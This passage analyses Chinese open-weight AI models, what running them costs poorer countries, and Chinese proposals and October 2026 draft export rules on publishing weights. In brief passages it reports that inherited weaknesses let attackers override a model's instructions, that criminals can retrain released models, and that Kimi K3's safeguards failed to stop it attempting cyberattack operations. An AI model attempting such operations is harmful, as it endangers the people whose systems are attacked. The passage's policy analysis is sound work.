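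Latin American and African developers have also pursued projects that depend less on any one foreign company. *South-South AI Collaboration*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Sharma and Munga (2026), describes LatAm-GPT, a project in which more than 30 institutions in Latin America and the Caribbean have pooled over eight terabytes of regional data. Chile's national AI centre coordinates the work, and the contributors generally keep ownership of their data. South Africa's InkubaLM is a small model for languages such as Swahili, Hausa and Zulu, designed to do much of its processing on users' own devices. Its makers gave up general ability so that it would be cheap to run.

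### What free weights leave unpaid

A model's size matters because its weights have to fit in fast memory while it runs. The memory they need, in bytes, is the number of weights times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers usually train with about 16 bits per weight. Rounding each weight to 4 bits cuts the memory to a quarter, usually with some loss of accuracy.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced as an open-weight model in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Feng and Zhang. At 4 bits each, these take up 1.4 terabytes. A common type of accelerator, the specialized chip that runs such models, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 needs at least 18 of them.

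| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | 80-gigabyte accelerators | Accelerators at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | 1, or a good laptop | 1 |
| A large Qwen3 model | 235 billion | 118 GB | 2 | 6 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 1.2 TB | 15 | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 18 | 70 |

These minimums cover only the weights. The system also needs memory for each conversation it is handling, and more for long documents. Accelerators often come in servers of eight, so a buyer would probably get three servers, or 24 accelerators, to run Kimi K3.

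Most large Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, which greatly reduces computation and electricity use but does little to reduce the memory needed. The model has many groups of weights and uses only a few of them for each token. The "A95B" in the name of Alibaba's model normally means that 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion weights, about 4%, are active at a time. The whole model still has to stay in memory because the next token may need a different group.

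If a ministry can rent accelerators for $2 an hour each, including electricity, running 24 of them all year would cost about $420,000. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 through its own API, so the same money would buy about 28 billion output tokens. At 500 tokens per answer, that is 56 million answers a year, or about 150,000 a day.

A ministry with traffic below the break-even point would save money by paying Moonshot to run the model. Charges for input would lower that point somewhat, and the wages of the engineers who maintain the servers would raise it. Either way, most small users of the largest models are better off paying for a service, even though the weights are free. They still gain something from the release, because other companies can host the same model, and a customer who dislikes Moonshot's prices or location can use one of them instead.

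A model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop, so a school or clinic could run it without a reliable internet connection. It will make more mistakes than Kimi K3 and contain less knowledge, but with good local training it may be enough for translation or farming advice in one language.

Large computers are particularly scarce in the places where Chinese diplomats promise the most. China Daily itself reports that computing power is costly and hard to find in many African countries. Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang of Fudan University write in a section heading of a July 2026 report that computing power and chips determine who gets in. India has a public pool of about 18,000 accelerators and subsidizes their use, according to Sharma and Munga, so it could find 24 quite easily. Sharma and Munga doubt that many smaller or poorer countries could pay for a similar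 scheme. They suggest sharing machines across a region, as South Africa's national computing centre already does with neighbouring countries.

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) lists four things that countries need for AI: connectivity, computing power, context (data, algorithms and applications) and digital skills. Released model weights provide part of the context, and China's courses help a little with digital skills. A country still has to pay for connectivity and computing power itself, borrow the money, or accept a supplier's terms.

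### Do open weights make a country less dependent?

Khalid argues that no country should build its national infrastructure on a closed model, because a foreign government can change its export laws and cut off access overnight. He says that once users have downloaded an open model, "the technology is theirs," so a Brazilian university or a South African bank can run the weights on its own servers for as long as it likes.

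He is right about the downloaded copy, and the abrupt changes in American policy during 2026 bear out his warning. But he overstates how well local security researchers can inspect open systems to make sure they meet domestic standards. Access to the weights lets researchers test a model's behavior more thoroughly, but they cannot read directly from the weights what the model learned or whether it will misbehave in an unusual situation.

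Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that poorer countries depend on richer ones for computing power, data and expertise, and end up with systems designed for conditions elsewhere. Okolo runs a research organization in Washington, and Raji is a Nigerian lawyer. They note that skilled people often leave for better-paid jobs abroad, and that only 37% of Africans use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. They count China's Baidu, along with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among the companies that set standards for everyone else.

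Okolo and Raji are writing about AI in general, and open weights address part of their criticism. If a model contains too little information about Uganda, Ugandans who have the weights can train it on more. But they still need the engineers and machines that Okolo and Raji say are missing.

Sharma and Munga worry about reliance on foreign infrastructure, cloud services and proprietary models. A country that adopts an open-weight model no longer needs a proprietary one, but if it rents a Chinese or American cloud to run the model, it still relies on foreign infrastructure and cloud services. The cloud company can raise its prices or close the account, as the owner of a closed model could, although the customer can move the same weights to another host.

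An older example of technology transfer helps explain why the right to modify AI models matters. From the 1970s, Brazil taught African countries the farming methods that had transformed its own savannah. Some of these methods damaged soils and used too much water, so farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia developed versions better suited to local conditions. Open weights allow this kind of adaptation, while a finished system that runs on the supplier's terms may not.

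Updates are the weakest part of Khalid's case, because downloading a model gives a country no right to later versions. How much this matters depends on what the country owns. If Sunflower's makers keep their Ugandan training data, they can use it again on a later Qwen, or on an American or French model if Alibaba stops releasing weights. They would have to pay for training and testing again, but would not have to collect text from scratch. A ministry that has only downloaded a model and built a website for it would have less to reuse.

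Djibouti depends more heavily on its supplier. Its new weather equipment combines a Chinese chip and a Chinese forecasting model, and MAZU draws on Chinese satellites. Djibouti's forecasters cannot replace these by downloading alternatives. Accepting this dependence may be sensible for a small country, because it needs good flood warnings this year more than it needs independence from its supplier in a decade.

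Open weights thus give the most independence to countries and organizations that can use fairly small models and have people able to adapt them. For the largest models, most users will depend on whoever runs the servers. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, Sunflower would keep working and its makers would have time to look for another base model. A ministry that relied on Moonshot's API would have access only as long as Moonshot, or another company with the weights and enough accelerators, kept selling it.

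## Chinese proposals to limit the release of weights, 2025 to August 2026

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models. By then, Chinese specialists had been writing for about two years about how to regulate open models. A national safety framework of September 2025 described some dangers of released weights, and in May 2026 a law professor proposed three tiers of control, with the most sensitive technology withheld. None of these ideas had become law by mid-August, and Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 less than three weeks after the Reuters report.

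### Open models in the 2025 safety framework

China's cybersecurity standards committee and its computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The internet regulator guided the work, and contributors came from universities, state-linked institutes and companies, including Alibaba, which publishes many models itself.

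The framework is not binding, and the official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a technical document. But such documents can quickly become rules in China. Within four months of the first version, published in September 2024, the committee had drafted a list of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025.

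According to China Daily, the drafters said in the preface that they made the update partly because small, efficient open models had made AI much easier to deploy. Sheehan and Singer write that the drafters saw two dangers in open models, one of which is that defects spread. If a base model has a weakness that lets an attacker override its instructions, a hospital assistant and a translation service built on it may both inherit the weakness, and the original developer cannot repair the copies inside those products. Programmers in poorer countries who build on Chinese weights face the same risk.

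The other danger is that released models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". The drafters' remedy was to assess more carefully how flaws spread from base models and open models. That might catch inherited defects, but it would do little to stop criminals from retraining a sound model for fraud or hacking.

Like the emergency measures Xi called for in 2026, several of the framework's other safeguards work only while a developer holds the weights. They include circuit breakers, "one-click control" for extreme situations and, according to Geopolitechs, the ability to roll back to an earlier version. The framework also calls for developers to exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from the training data. This suits open models better because every copy then lacks the knowledge, though a group that had the material could add it through further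 training.

The framework also has five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the level depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A health regulator could grade a diagnostic system this way, but when a developer publishes weights, nobody yet knows how, or how widely, people will use the model, so a reviewer would have to judge it almost entirely by its abilities.

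Sheehan and Singer think the drafters were writing mainly for a domestic audience. Officials released the framework during China's annual cybersecurity week, not at the UN meetings the following week, where they presented the AI+ initiative. Foreign governments could read about the dangers in an official English translation, but Chinese diplomats had not included these warnings in their offer.

### Researchers and lawyers who wanted limits

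The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research institute, tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Its researchers warned that such models could make large cyberattacks possible without human operators, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety organization Concordia AI.

Even supporters of open models thought such warnings needed an answer. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Shanghai report from the day before the 2025 Action Plan, praises open release for giving ordinary workers access to AI. It also treats the safety risks as unsolved and closes with proposals for "responsible" open-source AI, a qualifier much like the one in China's 2024 capacity-building plan. A Chinese paper on AI and synthetic biology, *Ethical Governance Challenges of Open Source Models for Disruptive Technologies*, argues that open release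 increases the risks of knowledge that people can use for good or harm, and recommends grading those risks.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, name several lawyers who want stricter rules for some classes of model than for others. One is Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of a "model law" on AI, an academic proposal that no legislature commissioned.

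Another is Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, who is also unusually frank about the Global South. In a June 2026 article with Xu Lei, Zhang called powerful open weights a digital public good and argued that countries receiving them would "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. Zhang considered this more persuasive than exporting the rules alone. Tiered release would fit that strategy well, since China could keep spreading its standards through ordinary models while withholding the weights of a few sensitive ones.

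Huang Li proposed a more definite test in research funded through a major state social-science project. It was a negative list, which names what developers may not do and allows everything else. Developers could not publish weights that would help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems or work out how to synthesize components of biological or chemical weapons. The weapons test covers a fairly narrow body of knowledge, but the vulnerability test could cover most good coding models, because finding a bug to exploit takes the same skill as finding one to fix.

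*China's Open-source Large AI Models and the Global Digital Divide*, a 2026 paper on the benefits that Chinese diplomats promise, credits open models with lowering costs and barriers for poorer countries. Its abstract lists disputes over data sovereignty, clashes between licences and intellectual property, and fragmented international rules as risks, but not misuse.

### Chen Bing's three tiers

Chen Bing of Nankai University made the proposal that drew the most attention. He presented it in May 2026 at a roundtable of legal experts convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, and an official court journal published a summary. The setting gave the proposal some prestige but no legal force, since the court does not write export rules.

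As Cheung and Wang describe the scheme, a developer releasing basic or general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file a description of it with the regulator, and could then presumably go ahead. A small translation model would probably qualify, and its users abroad would notice no difference.

Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face substantive export controls. Publishing a model's weights on a site such as Hugging Face also exports them, because anyone abroad can download them immediately. Reviewers could approve a release, block it, or perhaps ask for stronger safeguards first. A foreign start-up that builds on one of these models would not know whether or when the next version would be released.

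Under Chen's proposal, core technology bearing on national security would in principle not be released, though Chen allowed for limited opening within a strictly controlled scope. For weights, this would have to mean sharing them only with vetted holders such as ministries or banks, because weights that anyone in China could download would soon be copied abroad.

Potkin (2026), in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, the Reuters report of 7 July, summarizes the same roundtable differently. In that version, developers could not release the most sensitive *frontier* models publicly, or could offer them only within China. In Cheung and Wang's version, all frontier technology would be reviewed, and only the national-security core would stay closed. A ban on all frontier models would withdraw the models that made China attractive as a supplier, whereas a ban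 on a small core might go unnoticed in most countries. Neither Potkin nor Cheung and Wang explain who would classify the models, by what criteria or how quickly.

### June to August 2026

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June | The US government bars foreign nationals from two models made by the American company Anthropic | Government order, reported by Potkin |
| June to early July | MOFCOM leads meetings on limiting overseas access to Chinese models | Anonymous sources, reported by Potkin |
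| By 7 July | The US government lifts its controls on one of the two models | Government action, reported by Potkin |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 | Company release |
| 17 July | Xi Jinping encourages open source and calls for AI to stay controllable | Official speech |
| 27 July | Moonshot uploads Kimi K3's weights | Company release |
| 13 August | Alibaba publishes the weights of a large Qwen3.8 model | Company release |

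The American order covered Fable, a model for the general public, and Mythos, a model for cybersecurity professionals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable after the company added safeguards, but in early July only some "trusted" American organizations could use Mythos.

Chinese officials saw the episode as both a precedent and a threat. Two of Potkin's sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit weaknesses in software and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said China needed its own Mythos. Such a model would be useful to Chinese defenders whether or not its developer released the weights.

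Potkin's three anonymous sources for the MOFCOM meetings all said that officials had met leading companies over the previous month to discuss restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two sources said the discussion covered both closed and more open models, and two said the scope was undecided and might extend only to future models. Only one source reported discussion of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national-security offence and of restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

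The ministry, the state planning agency and the three companies did not respond to Reuters. Potkin could not find out how any restriction would work, and cited the court roundtable only as a possible hint. None of the sources said that officials had adopted Chen's tiers.

The OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), an AI-generated summary dated 21 July, adds chip technology and training data to the list of possible controls. It names the same three companies, so it may partly describe the same meetings. Its date is therefore weak evidence that talks continued after Xi's speech.

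Xi endorsed open source ten days after the Reuters report, and some observers took this as his answer to it. Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, doubts this reading in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The words Xi used for open source and openness go back to a 2017 national AI plan, written before large language models mattered, and his next point was about security and control. Webster concluded that the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

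Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the day before the speech. Within a day it became the first Chinese model to top a leaderboard for front-end coding, displacing Fable 5, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. Moonshot then uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

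Webster argues that officials could have stopped the upload, so they evidently found the risk acceptable. Their reasons are less clear. Moonshot had exhibited the model at the conference where Xi spoke, and blocking it ten days later would have embarrassed the government in front of its new WAICO partners. But officials may have thought the model was not dangerous enough to stop, or that it was a valuable advertisement for Chinese AI. No official publicly cited the promise to developing countries as the reason. The release does not show that MOFCOM had dropped its plans, since any limits might have applied only to later models.

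On the same day, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the logic of tiers to a general audience. A state outlet would probably not have done this if the leadership had ruled tiers out, but an online commentary is much weaker evidence of policy than a regulation.

### What the limits would be for

Semafor pointed out that limits on model releases would damage China's standing with poorer countries, to which it presents open models as a tool for development. The extent of the damage would depend on the purpose of the limits. Writing for DigiChina, Rebecca Arcesati found it unclear whether the talk of export controls came from concern about how AI systems might behave or from growing preoccupation with leaks of technology and know-how. Officials might also want to stop attackers from misusing models, or to gain leverage with Washington.

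Preventing misuse is the reason for limiting releases that fits best with China's offer of open models. Developing countries are also targets of cyberattacks, often with weaker defences. A rule would need to cover only the models that give attackers substantial help, and developers could still sell access to those through an API. But criminals in China could also misuse these models, so the same reasoning would justify withholding the weights from domestic users as well as foreigners.

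If officials feared losing control of an AI system, they would want its weights kept on servers that someone could shut down. They could still allow customers in any country, because closing Kenyan users' accounts, for example, would not make the model easier to control. Poorer countries could keep using the service but could not hold their own copies of the weights.

Protecting know-how is much harder to reconcile with the offer, since China would be keeping a model from poorer countries because it is valuable. This motive also best fits what Reuters reported. The meetings dealt with *overseas* access, covered closed models that developers can already monitor, and included talk of leaks and investors. In April the state planning agency had ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China. Bloomberg reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such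 as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad, though Reuters could not immediately verify this (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

Officials could protect much of this know-how with a rule that stops companies from publishing their methods but still lets them release weights. Released weights reveal a model's design and allow others to train their own models on its answers, but they do not contain the training data or a record of failed experiments. This rule would hurt a foreign laboratory trying to catch up more than a Ugandan charity adapting a finished model.

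The evidence for a bargaining motive is weaker. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggested that Beijing wanted a power like Washington's to control access to dangerous models. With that power, Beijing could offer to loosen its controls in exchange for concessions such as better access to American chips, but none of Potkin's sources mentioned a trade. A trade would be awkward to defend in Nairobi or Jakarta, where people would gain or lose access to the models because of talks their governments had no part in.

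### Whether a crackdown was coming

Analysts disagreed about what would follow. The Wire China wrote on 26 July that open models had so far suited both the industry and Beijing, but that limits "may now be necessary". Cheung and Wang thought the government was converging on a tiered system and did not expect a general ban. Their evidence was mostly scholars' proposals, the CCTV account and the Reuters report, which is stronger evidence that the idea was spreading than that ministries had agreed on it.

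Thorbecke (2026) argued in April, in *Why China Can't Quit 'Open' AI*, that China could not easily give up openness, and Cheung and Wang give several reasons why that might be so, none of which depends on a promise to the Global South. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Publishing weights lets programmers elsewhere improve Chinese models and Chinese chipmakers tune their products to them. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that his company had to be open to enter the American market, because people there "just don't accept your API".

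Companies could also close their models without a government order. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and earlier in 2026 Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks Alibaba most likely did this for business reasons. According to Chinese media reports cited by Cheung and Wang, Alibaba's engineers had wanted to release weights in full, while its managers wanted more income from the API. Alibaba went back to publishing its top models with Qwen3.8 but followed Moonshot in asking outside firms that host them for a share of the revenue, so a host in Lagos, for example, might have to pay to use the published weights.

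A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people have the computers to run them on a scale that threatens China. The one country that has them, the United States, already has better models. This argument is reasonable for states but weaker for criminals. A gang looking for vulnerabilities in a hospital's software may need only one copy of Kimi K3, and renting enough accelerators to run it would cost about $48 an hour, at $2 per accelerator.

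Webster expected officials to restrict releases only when security risks that they could not reduce in other ways outweighed the economic and reputational benefits. He thought political dissent was an unlikely trigger because the state already monitors online communication closely. Cyberattacks were a more plausible trigger. An American and British government evaluation rated the offensive cyber abilities of leading Chinese models well below those of the best American ones, but also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting such operations. A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might also alarm leaders, though they could respond by filtering training data or strengthening refusals instead of banning releases.

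Webster also suggested that Chinese officials could wait before acting. If the best open Chinese models are about six months behind the American leaders, dangerous behaviour should appear in the United States first, giving officials time to block the next Chinese release. The plan depends on China staying behind, which its leaders do not want, and assumes that a model's dangers become apparent soon after its release.

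Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on Qwen, questioned that second assumption at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026. According to 贾 (2026), in *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来*, he accepted that open models have safety problems that closed ones do not, but rejected a proposal to restrict models by ability. He said that today's tests may underestimate what a model can do, and that better training methods could bring out hidden abilities years later. He wanted laws and industry norms that deal with matters outside the model.

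Alibaba would have to comply with any tiers, so Liu had an interest in opposing them. His argument also supports a stricter conclusion than his own, because if tests underestimate released models, a cautious regulator would set the threshold lower. Guangming Online reported that the DeepSeek engineer Gao Xi, on the same panel, conceded that open release could worsen AI's safety problems. DeepSeek was studying whether it could limit some of a model's abilities before releasing it.

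## The October 2026 draft export rules and their treatment of open models

On 16 October 2026, about three months after Reuters reported on talks between officials and AI companies, MOFCOM and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48. The draft would add the core technology of China's largest and strongest models to the country's list of restricted exports. Developers would need a licence to publish the weights of these models, but MOFCOM promises to grant it more or less on filing. The rules would not apply to models that are already public.

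### A draft list and a duty to register

The announcement combines a proposal with an order. The proposal would add 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. MOFCOM (商务部, 2026) invited comments until 15 November on the choice of technologies, the technical limits and the planned exemptions. The proposal is not binding until the ministries adopt a final catalogue.

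The order took effect on the day of publication. Until the final catalogue is in force, a company must register on a MOFCOM website before it exports any of the 40 technologies. Exports already under way must also be registered. Registration is required when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and in any other case that MOFCOM specifies. The company must enter its own details and the recipient's, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price.

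In answers to reporters published by the state broadcaster CCTV, MOFCOM said it wanted to gauge demand for such exports and guard against risks. It left companies to judge whether their technology was on the list. Through registration, the ministry learns of a planned export beforehand, which gives officials time to contact the company. Registration is not a permit, however, and the announcement does not tell companies to wait for a reply.

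The announcement does not explicitly classify publishing weights as an export. An open licence allows people abroad to use Chinese technology, so it plausibly falls under licensing, and DeepSeek appears to have read the rule that way. The form was evidently designed for ordinary sales, since it calls for a single recipient, destination and price, which a download page does not have.

### Prohibited and restricted technology

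Companies may not export prohibited technology and need a licence to export restricted technology. Of the 40 proposed entries, 14 are prohibited and 26 restricted. The table lists the main AI entries, as described by MOFCOM, by Rong Zhihui (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (South Reviews magazine), and by Stan (2026) in *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs*.

| Area | Prohibited | Restricted |
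|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service; core technology of models above any of three thresholds |
| Agents | High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set levels of performance |
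| Computing | None reported | Design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, or with stacked components; fast links for large clusters |

Under China's Data Security Law, "core data" includes data concerning national security and the foundations of the economy, and "important data" is a broader class below it. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explanation from a CCTV commentary account, points out that the data rules apply to models of any size. A mapping or weather model small enough to run on a laptop could therefore need a licence even if a much larger model trained on ordinary web text did not.

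The draft rules set separate limits for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. According to Rong, an agent would be restricted if it could plan a chain of at least 20 subtasks, splitting up the work with 80% accuracy and completing 90% of the subtasks. It would also be restricted if it could choose correctly among 200 outside tools 90% of the time and succeed as often when combining three or more. These limits matter for open models because developers often publish agent software along with the weights. A company could stay below every threshold for large models and still have to register its agent software.

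### Three thresholds for large models

A model's core technology would be restricted if the model met any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications)
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which for practical purposes means weights
- its capability ranks among the world's top ten.

Stan writes that the core technology would include weights and source code. He cites a Bloomberg report that the ranking would depend on tests of qualities such as performance and safety.

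Developers can estimate the number of training operations with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, parameters that are inactive for a token add nothing to the total.

Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. To reach that threshold, its developer would have to train it on about 333 trillion tokens, or keep the same data and raise the active parameters to about 556 billion. But if the model has 2.8 trillion total parameters, as Kimi K3 does, it exceeds the size threshold and its core technology is restricted regardless of the compute used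 to train it.

The invented models below show how the conditions interact.

| Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 2.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | Yes, because of its size |
| 50 billion | 1.6 trillion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | Only if it ranks in the top ten |
| 600 billion | 600 billion | 30 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes, because of its training |
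| 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10^23 | Only if it ranks in the top ten, which is unlikely |

The formula covers the main training run. If officials also counted the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, the first model's total would rise. But reinforcement learning would need about ten times as many operations as the main run to bring the total to the threshold, so size will probably matter more for Chinese developers, who are short of chips and favour sparse designs.

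The draft names no models. According to Rong, Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

Size is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. A developer could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters and give up very little. The ranking condition would cover some of these models, since it follows ability more closely, but it is hard to apply because the developer has to decide whether to file before release, and outside testers usually rank a model only after they get access to it. A model can also drop out of the top ten because better ones have appeared, without becoming any less dangerous.

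That last feature makes more sense if the aim is to protect a technological lead. MOFCOM said it would remove technology from the catalogue once it was no longer advanced, and a top-ten rule does this without an amendment.

A US rule of January 2025, since rescinded, used the same figure of 10^26 operations. Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* explains that American companies would have needed licences to export closed weights above that line. The rule did not apply to open-source models, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025). An American developer could therefore have published a model of any size without a licence, whereas the Chinese draft would require a developer to file first. The American rule was stricter on closed weights, but the Chinese draft would, at least on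 paper, give the government more control over open releases.

### How a model could leave China

MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. It gives quite different results for different kinds of user.

| Route | Treatment under the draft | Who might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the rules | A Ugandan group adapting an existing Qwen model |
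| New open release of a restricted model | Automatic licence | The same group, waiting for the next version |
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the rules | A start-up in Lagos buying answers by the token |
| Lightweight version running on a user's device | Outside the rules | Someone with a Chinese phone |
| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence | A bank in Jakarta served from a nearby data centre |
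| Unpublished restricted model on a customer's servers abroad | Ordinary licence | A health ministry that wants to keep its records in-house |

Most users in developing countries would notice no change. People who pay for a Chinese model through an API would keep their access even if the rules restricted the model itself. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models altogether. API access also suits the Chinese government, because developers keep control of a model they run as a service.

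The health ministry is in a worse position. It wants control over its own data but has chosen a model whose developer keeps the weights private, so its supplier would have to apply for a licence and wait. The same would apply to ERNIE 5.0 because, as Rong notes, a closed model does not qualify for the exclusion for public technology.

Read literally, the draft makes it easier to release a powerful model publicly than to install it for one foreign hospital. The difference is greatest for AI that finds software vulnerabilities. This technology is restricted, so a company would need an ordinary licence to provide it privately to a foreign bank that wanted to test its defences. But the automatic licence covers open-sourcing AI technology in general, so the same company could apparently post the tool where anyone, including criminals, could download it.

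MOFCOM's first stated reason for the AI controls is to keep dangerous technology from "non-state actors" and other malicious users. But the licensing arrangement fits better with a wish to stop Chinese technology from passing quietly into foreign ownership. If the ministry were mainly concerned with misuse, it would have arranged the licences the other way round and reviewed public release most closely.

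Rong traces the draft partly to the sale of Manus to Meta, which Chinese authorities ordered undone in April. Manus had developed its AI agent in China, then moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore a few months before the deal. The registration duty now covers any listed technology whose owner comes under foreign control, so officials would learn of a similar sale in advance.

Open release does not pose this problem in the same way. Meta could download a published Chinese model, but so could its competitors, and Meta would not get the engineers, the training data or exclusive rights to the next version.

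### What an automatic licence leaves to the state

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained the 2.8-trillion-parameter model described above and wants to publish it under the MIT licence. While the catalogue is still a draft, the company compares the model with the thresholds, finds it too large and registers the release. It can then upload the weights. Once uploaded, the model is public technology, and nobody needs Chinese permission to copy, host or adapt it.

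Once the final catalogue takes effect, the company would need a licence as well. For ordinary restricted technology, regulations from 2001 give officials 30 working days to decide on an application and another 15 to check the signed contract, or about nine weeks in total. In the summer of 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8 only 17 days after Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3, so a developer could lose its lead during a nine-week wait.

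For open release, MOFCOM promises automatic licences and other conveniences that would "basically" (基本) allow companies to export as soon as they file. If the promise holds, the paperwork might take the Hangzhou company an afternoon. It would have to file again for the model's successor, because the exclusion covers only what has already been published.

If the licence form resembles the registration form, officials would learn from each filing who was about to publish a large model and what the developer said it was for. They would not necessarily learn whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, because test results are not among the main items that companies have to register. The filings would therefore be a rather weak safety check, but they could work well for keeping track of China's leading developers.

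Officials could also delay a release. The word "basically" allows for exceptions, and an official could ask for more information or phone the company and suggest that it wait. A company that depends on the same government for data-centre permits and public contracts would probably agree. No written refusal would be needed, so foreign users might know only that the release was late.

Officials would find it harder to refuse an automatic licence, but they could still block an export by deciding that the technology is prohibited, since no licence is available for prohibited technology. The entry on malicious code gives them the most room to do this. Any good coding model can write some malicious code if its safeguards fail. The entry would affect few open models if it covers only tools built for that purpose, but it could include most of the best ones if it covers general models with the ability.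 The data rules raise a similar problem, since a developer may not be able to prove that trillions of tokens of training text contain no core data.

The ministries can also change the catalogue. In August 2020, when ByteDance was under pressure to sell TikTok's American business, they added technology for personalized recommendations to the restricted list. ByteDance then needed the Chinese government's approval to sell the app with its algorithm. Before the change, the government could have influenced the deal only informally.

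An automatic licence for open models would put officials in a similar position with little immediate burden on developers. Companies would be used to filing and the ministry would have staff to read the forms, so if officials later wanted to hold back a class of models, they would only have to stop making the licence automatic.

### Extra help for WAICO members

In its answers, MOFCOM also offered "more convenience and support" (更多便利和支持) for technology exports that WAICO members need in order to build capacity, share technology and write rules together. The main text of the announcement does not mention WAICO, and the spokesperson did not say what the support would be.

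The offer would add little for open models. Once a developer has published weights, a programmer in Nigeria can download them as easily as one in Kenya, although only Kenya has signed the WAICO agreement. The offer matters for exports that would otherwise need an ordinary licence. If both countries' health ministries wanted to run the same unpublished Chinese model on their own servers, Kenya's supplier might get its permit sooner or with fewer conditions than Nigeria's.

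Released weights would therefore remain close to a public good, and faster access to restricted technology would be a club good for WAICO members. If Chinese developers kept their best models closed, or if open-source licences stopped being automatic, that faster access would become much more valuable, and countries outside WAICO would have a stronger reason to join.

China would find it hard to restrict model weights to a club of member countries. Any member that received a copy could leak it, and one leak would end the exclusivity. Members are more likely to get a model installed on servers that a Chinese company operates, perhaps with engineers to adapt it. That would be useful but would leave them dependent on the supplier.

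The preference for WAICO members is also hard to reconcile with the case state media have made for the draft. Yuyuan Tantian criticizes the United States for treating countries differently according to how sensitive they are, and for forming a "small circle" of democracies to control the supply of AI. It presents China's rules as non-discriminatory and based on objective technical limits. That is a fair description of the thresholds, which apply to every destination, but not of the WAICO provision, which takes membership into account. Chinese officials could answer that other countries are free to join WAICO, whereas no country can easily change how sensitive the United States considers it.

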